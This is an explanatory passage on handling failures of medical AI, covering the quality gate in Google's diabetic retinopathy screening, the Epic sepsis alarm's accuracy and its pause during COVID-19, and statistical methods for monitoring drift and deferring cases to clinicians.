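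Researchers disagree about whether a model should flag images from an unfamiliar scanner or learn to handle them. Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that can handle them. They found that training a model to be unsure about outliers, a common way to improve detection, lowered its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than ten percentage points. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data are often too scarce to make a model that robust, so flagging the new scanner may be the more useful goal. A hospital can find out which approach suits it by checking the model's accuracy on a few hundred scans from the new machine.

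The model can also get familiar images wrong, and there are many more of them. If the model in the clinic errs on 10% of the 980 familiar scans, it makes 98 mistakes on them, compared with at most 20 on the OOD scans. A perfect OOD detector would catch none of the 98 mistakes on familiar scans.

Catching a classifier's errors on familiar images requires a different score. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on this task across six medical datasets. None consistently beat the maximum softmax probability, which did badly at finding OOD images in OpenMIBOOD. The study also concluded that a score that detects OOD images well may not detect ordinary errors well. A hospital therefore needs both kinds of check, with separate thresholds. It may also want to send the alarms to different people, since a radiographer can sort out a misrouted scan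 but a doubtful diagnosis needs a doctor.

Whether an OOD check is worth its false alarms depends on how often the model is wrong about the OOD images it catches. With the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, 2 for a review and 50 for an error, the detector that stops 313 scans to find 19 OOD ones adds 626 in review costs. If the model would get all 19 wrong, the detector saves 950, which is more than the reviews cost. If the model would get only half of them wrong, the detector saves 475, which is less than the reviews cost, leaving aside any mistakes that reviewers happen to correct on familiar scans. The detector breaks even when the model's error rate on the OOD scans is about two-thirds. A chest classifier is certain to exceed that rate on images of knees but probably won't on chest X-rays from a new scanner.

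## Eye screening in Thailand and the cost of rejecting images

A photograph can be too dark or blurred to support a diagnosis, so many medical AI systems have a *quality gate*, a check that rejects poor images before the diagnostic model analyzes them. Google built a strict one into its system for detecting *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In Thai clinics the gate worked as designed, but patients whose photographs it rejected had to travel to a specialist, and many of them may not have needed to see one.

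Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the AI arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist. They typically sent normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and answers usually took another week or two. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message and heard back within days. Most nurses felt they could spot the disease but not grade it. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

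The AI system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The model was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a blur or a dark patch can hide the features needed for a definite result.

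Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses who thought the eyes looked healthy were frustrated and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the pictures. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean hardship, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Slow internet also delayed patients whose pictures were fine, because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

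The default action became worse for patients with mediocre photographs once the AI was introduced. Previously, an ophthalmologist looked at the picture, and the patient travelled only if the ophthalmologist recommended it. If the AI rejected the picture, the patient had to travel without an ophthalmologist looking at it first.

### How a quality gate works

A quality gate estimates whether an image has enough usable detail, which an OOD score does not. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the gate in IDx-DR, an American system for the same disease. Separate detectors check the area of retina in view, the focus, the colour balance and the exposure. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the four photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The operator can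 then try again while the patient is still in the chair.

Developers choose how good an image has to be for the diagnostic model to read it. A higher threshold makes the model more accurate on the images it reads, because it rejects blurred images in which the model could miss disease, but it also leaves more people without a result.

A rejection catches disease only if the patient goes to the appointment. Let s be the model's *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it flags, on images near the threshold. If the model reads such an image, the share of sick patients who reach a doctor is s times the attendance rate among flagged patients. If the gate rejects it, the share is simply the attendance rate among rejected patients. Rejecting therefore finds more disease only when

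$$a_{\text{rejected}} > s \times a_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Suppose 100 patients have borderline images and 10 of them are sick. The model would correctly flag 7 sick patients and wrongly flag 9 healthy ones. If 80% of flagged patients attend their appointments, between 5 and 6 sick people reach a doctor and about 7 healthy people make a wasted trip. If a stricter gate rejects all 100 images and half of the patients attend, 5 sick people reach a doctor and 45 healthy people make a wasted trip, which is worse on both counts. Rejecting the images would find all 10 sick patients if a specialist were on site and everyone attended. Chow's rule compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error, but it assumes that the review happens.

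### What the rejections would cost a whole country

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of them a year, which is 2.7 million people. If the system had screened them all and rejected one in five, 540,000 people a year would have needed an appointment. The country had 200 retinal specialists. Had they seen everyone, each would have had 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day. Spread over all 1,500 of the country's ophthalmologists, the load would be 360 each. (This treats each rejected image as one rejected patient.)

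A later study in India gives an idea of how many of those trips a doctor could have prevented by looking at the image. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's system with panels of three American ophthalmologists on 4,537 images, one per patient. The system rejected 947 images (20.9%) and the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%), so the ophthalmologists could read at least 351, or 37%, of the images the system rejected.

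At that rate, doctors could have read the images of about 200,000 of the 540,000 Thai patients. About 10% of the readable Indian images showed sight-threatening disease. If the same share of these 200,000 patients had it, about 180,000 would have been sent to a specialist without having it. The true number could be lower, because the system rejects older patients' images more often and older patients may be more likely to have the disease.

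Doctors would not have been able to read the remaining 340,000 pictures either. The system was right to reject them, since a guess from an unreadable picture could have become a silent failure. The gate kept bad images away from the model, but the service had too few specialists to handle the rejected cases.

### The later Thai and Indian results

During the Thai study, Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work, but gives no numbers.

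*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. The retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure were slower and caught 84.8%. *Specificity*, the share of people without the condition who are correctly cleared, was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines eye disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images. The study left out people whose eyes nobody could photograph at all.

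In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) objected that the supposed benefits to the service, such as more patients keeping their referral appointments, were "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that specialist care might not be available to the patients a faster system refers. Both objections are stronger for patients whose images are rejected, because they are asked to make the trip without a diagnosis to persuade them.

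In India, where the system had screened about 600,000 people, Brant and colleagues found that it had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease on the images it could read. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so it missed none of them.

Those percentages leave out the unreadable images, which accounted for most of the referrals. Under the Indian rules, a patient needs a referral if either eye has an unreadable image, at least moderate retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina. The published counts imply that the system found referable disease in at most 906 images and rejected 947. It rejected about a third of images from patients over 60 and 15% of those from younger patients. The share of patients left without a result may differ from the share of images rejected, because staff could take up to three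 photographs per eye and then dilate the pupils, but a failure in one eye was enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues say that Google set the image-quality gate to favour diagnostic accuracy and that each institution could in principle adjust it.

Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the system has now been used for over one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia. In 2024, Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that partners in India and Thailand would aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. If a fifth of those still fail, over a million people will depend on how clinics handle rejected images.

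An image-quality check can also accept far too many unreadable images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports on a different system at a public health centre in Moga, in northern India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, and the AI rejected only 4. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataract, a clouding of the lens, and the AI rejected none of those. A patient with cataract may need an eye doctor regardless of the state of the retina, so accepting the image as readable loses a useful warning.

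### How American systems treat an unreadable image

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three retinal systems, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The first was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, and the others are EyeArt and AEYE-DS. IDx-DR works without a doctor reading the images, so its instructions have to specify in advance what happens when it can't give a result. Besides "detected" and "not detected", IDx-DR and AEYE-DS can return "insufficient quality".

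In its 2018 decision on IDx-DR, reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA says that a patient without a result should always be retested immediately or referred to an eye care provider. It warns that a patient who still gets no result after drops have widened the pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract, and should be examined. The trial supports this caution, since 10 of the 33 patients whose images stayed unreadable had more than mild retinopathy, about the same proportion as among those with readable images.

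Only 3.9% of patients in that trial ended without a result, and the AEYE-DS figure, also in the records at Innolitics, was 0.9%. These are final rates for patients, after any repeat attempts the protocol allowed, so they can't be compared directly with Google's rejection rate of one image in five. The conditions were also easier, since IDx-DR's operators had four hours of training and used a single model of camera.

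| Study | No reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Disease counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, Thailand | Not separated from other referrals | 91.4% | 95.4% | Sight-threatening |
| Brant and colleagues, India | 20.9% of images | 95.9% | 94.9% | Sight-threatening |
| *Real-World Evaluation*, Moga | 0.6% of eyes | 78.9% | 98.1% | Needing referral |
| Abràmoff and colleagues, US | 3.9% of patients | 87.2% | 90.7% | More than mild |

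Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the studies counted different grades of disease and used different reference readings. A strict image-quality check also inflates the accuracy figures, because it excludes the hardest images.

IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, so it can't give a result for a person with one eye, however perfect the images are. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* describes a study without pupil dilation in which IDx-DR couldn't analyse 7.8% of patients because of missing images. The figure was 5.7% for RetCAD, which accepts between one and eight images per eye and can analyse a single eye.

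### Which repairs have evidence behind them

Retaking the photograph and dilating the pupils are the best-supported remedies for unreadable images. In the IDx-DR trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one attempt, 11.7% needed one or two retakes, and the remaining 23.6% needed dilating drops. Judging by the counts, most of this last group succeeded on the first attempt after the drops. The trial had no comparison group that kept retrying without drops, but these patients had already failed several times without them, so luck is an unlikely explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a review, also lists a hospital programme in which a dilation policy lowered the share of unreadable images, although other changes may have contributed.

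The trial protocol in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* allows three attempts at imaging, then up to 30 minutes for drops to widen the pupils, then three more attempts. A nurse with a full waiting room will not welcome the delay, but half an hour in the same clinic is much less of a burden on a patient than another day's travel. Young patients may be able to skip the wait, since *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* cites pilot studies in which they didn't need drops.

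The Indian comparison supports sending rejected images to a remote specialist, since it shows that doctors can read many of them. But nobody in these studies measured how many journeys remote reading prevented or how long patients waited for the answer. The workload looks manageable. If Thailand's specialists read only the rejected fifth, they would assess 540,000 patients' images a year instead of 2.7 million. Patients with poor images would get roughly the service everyone had before the AI, which is a reasonable form of graceful degradation.

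*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the Google team considered two other proposals, training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images. Both remain untested in these clinics. The first is doubtful where nurses can't grade severity, and their skill varied. The second could work, but a model that accepts more images may not read them correctly, whether it has been adapted or has only had its threshold lowered. A clinic can check this before changing anything by having specialists grade a few hundred stored rejects, running the model on the same images with the gate off, and counting the cases of disease it misses.

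## The Epic sepsis alarm and a change in its patients

Image-quality checks and OOD detectors examine inputs one at a time, so they can miss a change in a hospital's patients as a group. The University of Michigan's hospital faced such a change in April 2020 and switched off its sepsis alarm.

*Sepsis* is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in patients without sepsis.

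Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and a score at or above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. The first version is a *logistic regression*. It works like the toy model for lumps but uses many inputs, each with its own fixed weight. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to records from three health systems.

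### The first large outside test

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's sepsis alarm that the university's researchers published in 2021. They took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, and compared the rest with a definition of sepsis close to the official US ones. The alarm's AUROC was 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

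The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. In most of the cases the model caught, doctors were already giving antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or about four of the roughly 150 patients with alerts each week.

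According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had used a low alert threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the first version that range from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

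### What happened in April 2020

Michigan's committee for clinical AI ordered the alerts paused between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to distribution shift. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had fevers caused by a virus.

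*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, counting at most one per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
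| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Part of the rise was harmless and came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, the share of patients triggering them would have risen from 9.4% to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 extra alerts a day, an increase of 43%, when staff were already overstretched.

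These counts don't show that the model became less accurate, because Wong, Cao and colleagues had no data on which alerts were correct. Some probably were, since *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.2% of COVID-positive patients in five Massachusetts hospitals had sepsis associated with the virus. But many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response. Michigan therefore had good reason to pause the alarm even if its accuracy had not fallen.

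### Weak model, changed patients, unreliable labels

Michigan's test covered hospital stays that ended before the pandemic began, so the pandemic did not cause the low AUROC. Retraining the model on COVID-19 patients might have cut the extra alerts, but the model would still have missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in normal times.

Some of the weakness came from the labels, the record of which patients had sepsis and when. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that "clinicians miss sepsis". The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its alerts could reflect what the doctors receiving them already suspected.

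Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal definition at three o'clock. The order raises the model's score at 12:15. If a test measures warning time back from three o'clock, the model appears to have given almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Michigan's researchers avoided this error by discarding scores that came after an intervention.

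Labels can also miss the most important cases, in which a patient has sepsis but no clinician suspects it. The Sepsis-3 research definition counts an infection only if a clinician has ordered both a culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics, so this patient's records show no sepsis, and an alert counts as a false alarm. Once an alarm is in use, the opposite error can occur. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, a patient without sepsis may then meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct.

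### The second version

Epic released a second version of the alarm in 2022. This version uses many small decision trees in place of fixed weights, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

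| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 65% to 84%, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. Performance and thresholds still vary a lot between hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

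Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

Alerts also remain frequent. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

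The four systems were already using the model's alerts, so the alerts may have influenced the labels. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, by running the second version with its scores hidden from clinicians. Across 198,494 visits in 2024, its AUROC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

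Much of that success came from easy cases. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and under Sepsis-3 only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 89% to 75%. It also fell to 75% when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Under the same definition, using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture did not change the AUROC.

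By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alarm saves lives.

### How to monitor drift in the inputs

*Drift* is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes monitoring a model's inputs from monitoring the model itself, which means checking its outputs or, once the true outcomes are known, its accuracy.

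A team that monitors inputs first chooses a reference period in which the model worked acceptably. It divides each input into bins and records the share of patients in each. It then compares later weeks with the reference, often using the *population stability index* (PSI):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (c_i - r_i)\,\ln\frac{c_i}{r_i},$$

where r_i is the share of reference patients in bin i and c_i is the current share. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and every difference adds to it. Here is an invented example for body temperature:

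| Temperature | Reference | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37°C | 70% | 45% | −0.25 × ln(0.45/0.70) = 0.11 |
| 37°C to 37.9°C | 22% | 30% | 0.08 × ln(0.30/0.22) = 0.02 |
| 38°C or above | 8% | 25% | 0.17 × ln(0.25/0.08) = 0.19 |

The total is about 0.33. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the input is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted substantially, so someone should investigate.

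The rule of thumb does not account for the number of patients. With ten bins and only 100 patients a week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, a change that chance could not explain among thousands of patients. Yet with two bins, "alert" and "no alert", that rise gives a PSI of only 0.10.

### Control charts

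A *control chart* does allow for the number of patients. The team plots a figure such as the daily share of patients with an alert and draws limits around its usual value p:

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of patients. If nothing has changed, a point will fall outside the limits only about three times in a thousand.

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the average share across the 24 hospitals was 9.0%. A week after the first case, with 8,593 patients, the upper limit would have been 10.0%. The actual share was 10.6%, so a chart of the combined data would have signalled the change by the end of that week, at least a week before Michigan's pause.

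A single hospital has less data, so its upper limit is higher. With 290 patients, about the average for the group, the limit is 14.1%, and the same pattern would have crossed it a week later, only shortly before Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints. Real limits should be somewhat wider because the formula treats patients as independent from day to day, although many stay for several days. Nurses may notice a sudden shift that creates extra work about as quickly as a chart would detect it.

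Charts are more useful for slow changes that nobody notices. A *cumulative sum* chart adds up small deviations over time. Suppose the usual share is 9.0%, and the team ignores the first 0.2 points of any weekly excess and investigates when the running total reaches 2 points. If the share rises to 9.6% and stays there, it remains within the ordinary limits for 10,000 patients, but the total grows by 0.4 points a week, so the team investigates after five weeks.

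### When the true outcomes arrive late

To tell whether predictions have become worse, the team needs to know which patients developed sepsis. Checking too early gives a biased answer. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' data from Michigan, the median stay was 7.5 days for patients with sepsis and 0.7 days for the rest. A report on everyone discharged within three days would leave out most sepsis cases and make the alerts look less accurate than they were.

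To fix this, the team can group patients by the week they arrived and wait, perhaps four weeks, until nearly all of them have left the hospital. It then calculates sensitivity, calibration and the share of alerts that were right, and compares them with the figures from the original validation. If any has worsened by more than a margin fixed in advance, the team investigates.

In the meantime, a clinician can read a random sample of recent records, including those of patients who triggered no alert. Small samples reveal only large changes. If 12% of alerts are normally correct, a sample of 50 alerts should contain about six correct ones, but three or nine would not be unusual.

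### Input drift and accuracy can come apart

A hospital that opens a maternity ward will see a large shift in its patients' ages and sex, but its sepsis model may work as well as before. The cancelled operations of 2020 similarly changed the mix of patients without changing what a fever indicated in those who remained.

Predictions can also fail while the inputs look stable. Suppose 8% of patients have a fever, and 40% of those have bacterial sepsis. A new virus then replaces many of the bacterial infections, so 8% still have a fever, but only 10% of those have bacterial sepsis. The PSI for temperature is zero, and a model that relies on fever now overstates the risk fourfold.

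A model's AUROC can stay stable while its risk estimates become inaccurate, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven kidney injury prediction models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual ones. With a fixed alert threshold, this drift causes too many alerts or too few.

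Ordinary drift can be much milder than the pandemic's. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. A decline of that size over almost a decade is easy to miss without charting the model's performance.

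A hospital can detect some shifts without statistics because it causes them itself. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist of such changes includes new laboratory tests, new diagnosis codes, mergers with other hospitals and updates to the record system, which can unintentionally change what a variable means. They advise having the IT department flag these changes before they reach a model.

### Checking a closed tool against independent models

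Many commercial tools give a hospital only an answer. The detectors for medical images described earlier need a model's internal values, so they can't monitor such a tool. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from Stanford, the *Ensembled Monitoring Model* (EMM). It consists of five separate networks that do the same job as the commercial tool, in this case finding bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist can have more confidence in the tool's answer when more of the five networks agree with it.

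The researchers trained the five networks on up to 18,370 public scans and tested them on 2,919 scans from their own institution, using an FDA-cleared commercial tool.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The networks disagreed at least somewhat on 77% of the scans the tool got wrong, but also on 36% of those it got right. Sending every disputed scan for extra review would therefore create a lot of work, so the researchers set stricter rules. They advised radiologists to distrust a finding of bleeding if at most two networks agreed with it, and to distrust an all-clear only if none did.

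They then estimated the benefit at different rates of bleeding. Where 15% of scans show bleeding, reviewing the distrusted positive findings would raise the accuracy of positive findings by 11%, with false alarms on 0.45% of them. Reviewing distrusted all-clears looked less worthwhile. Where 5% of scans show bleeding, it would raise accuracy by 0.41% and cause false alarms on 1.4%. These estimates assume that the radiologist's second look is always right.

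Comparing those two percentages directly treats a missed bleed and a wasted review as equally bad. For every 1,000 all-clears, the extra check would raise about 14 false alarms and correct about 4 errors. At the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, 50 for an error and 2 for a review, the 18 reviews would cost 36 and the corrections would save 200. On that basis the check is worth having even where bleeding is rare, provided false alarms don't lead radiologists to ignore it.

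The main danger is the 138 scans on which all five networks agreed with a wrong answer. Most of the missed bleeds among them were very faint. The published counts imply that the tool and all five networks cleared 964 scans, of which 117, or 12%, showed bleeding. The test set contained an unusually high share of bleeds (45%). If the share were 15%, about 3% of the scans cleared unanimously would show bleeding. Even then, a radiologist who checks less carefully after a unanimous all-clear will miss some bleeds.

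The networks can make the same mistakes as the tool because they learn from similar scans, and perhaps the same ones (the vendor doesn't disclose its training data). Similarly, if a hospital built five sepsis models to check Epic's and all of them learned from clinicians' orders, they would tend to miss the same patients whose sepsis clinicians hadn't suspected.

The method also needs labelled scans for every new task. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that its performance differed by patients' sex, age and race. They suggest that a hospital could also track the level of agreement over time as a drift signal that needs no labels. That is a sensible use, but the published test did not include it.

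### Who switches the alarm off, and what replaces it

At Michigan, a standing committee had the authority to stop the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, recommend in their letter that every hospital have one, with an easy way for clinicians to report concerns and a reply to each person who does. Wong, Cao and colleagues also hold hospitals responsible for being able to assess and disable alerts quickly. It would also be sensible to name one person who can pause a model at night or at the weekend, and to let the committee decide later whether to restart it.

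When the alarm is off, clinicians use their own judgement and simple rules. The best-known set requires at least two abnormal results among temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Others add up points for abnormal vital signs. These rules are easy to understand and don't depend on a vendor, but they are vulnerable to the same change in patients. A COVID-19 patient with a fever and rapid breathing meets the two-result threshold without any bacterial infection. A hospital should therefore check how often the rules would flag patients before relying on them.

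Switching off a sepsis alarm can also harm patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. The studies cover many kinds of alert, and the lower risk may partly reflect other improvements made at the same time. Michigan's figures suggest that the first version of Epic's alarm might have helped about four late-treated patients a week, so the loss from switching it off would be modest. The loss would probably be greater with the second version.

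Hospitals can also come to depend on an alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems could not do without live alerts. Hospitals could practise the fallback on one ward, for a few hours at a time, to see whether staff can still manage without the model.

### What the FDA expects

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that separate vital sign readings generally don't count as a continuous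 signal. A nurse's routine readings would therefore not by themselves make a sepsis model a device, but a live feed from a bedside monitor could.

It isn't entirely clear whether the FDA still regulates sepsis alarms as medical devices, so a hospital can't assume that the agency has reviewed its sepsis model. CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. But National Law Review reports that the FDA has removed most of its earlier language excluding time-critical software from the exemption, though the language remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

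The manufacturer of software that counts as a medical device can ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new application. Such a plan would have to cover changes like retraining a model at each hospital, including what happens if the retrained model performs worse.

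Fang, Cheuy and colleagues note that regulators increasingly favour oversight throughout a product's life, but that there is still little guidance on real-time monitoring. They want vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of sale. That would help with closed tools, because hospitals can measure these tools' inputs and outputs but can't retrain them.

### Reporting failures to other hospitals

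A hospital that discovers a fault may have no quick way to warn other hospitals that use the same software. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, free and in confidence. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

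ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but the share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals aren't checking AI outputs for errors.

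Voluntary reports work best for failures that people can see. Michigan's nurses noticed within weeks that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts. But researchers found the 1,709 cases in which the same model had given no alert only when they reviewed the records. A hospital therefore needs to audit patients who triggered no alert as well as collect complaints about alerts.

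## Handing uncertain cases back to clinicians

Deferring a case to a clinician protects patients only if the AI system defers the right cases and the clinician decides them at least as well as they would without the system. Researchers have built many methods for choosing which cases to defer but have rarely tested what clinicians do with them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Clinicians who were told that a model was deferring to them left more patients without the treatment they needed than when they worked without AI.

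### Confidence thresholds and risk-coverage curves

The simplest way to choose which cases to hand back is to set a confidence threshold, such as the one Chow's rule gives. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the effect of every possible threshold. To draw one, developers rank test cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, then calculate its error rate on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

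For the 1,000 cases used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, the curve passes through these points:

| Cases the system keeps | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 90% | 23 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53 | 5.3% |

Handing the 100 most doubtful cases to clinicians halves the error rate on the rest. If the system deferred cases at random, the rate would stay at 5.3% however many it deferred. If its confidence were misleading, the rate could rise as it deferred more.

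The curve depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the cases, so a badly calibrated system can still have an excellent one.

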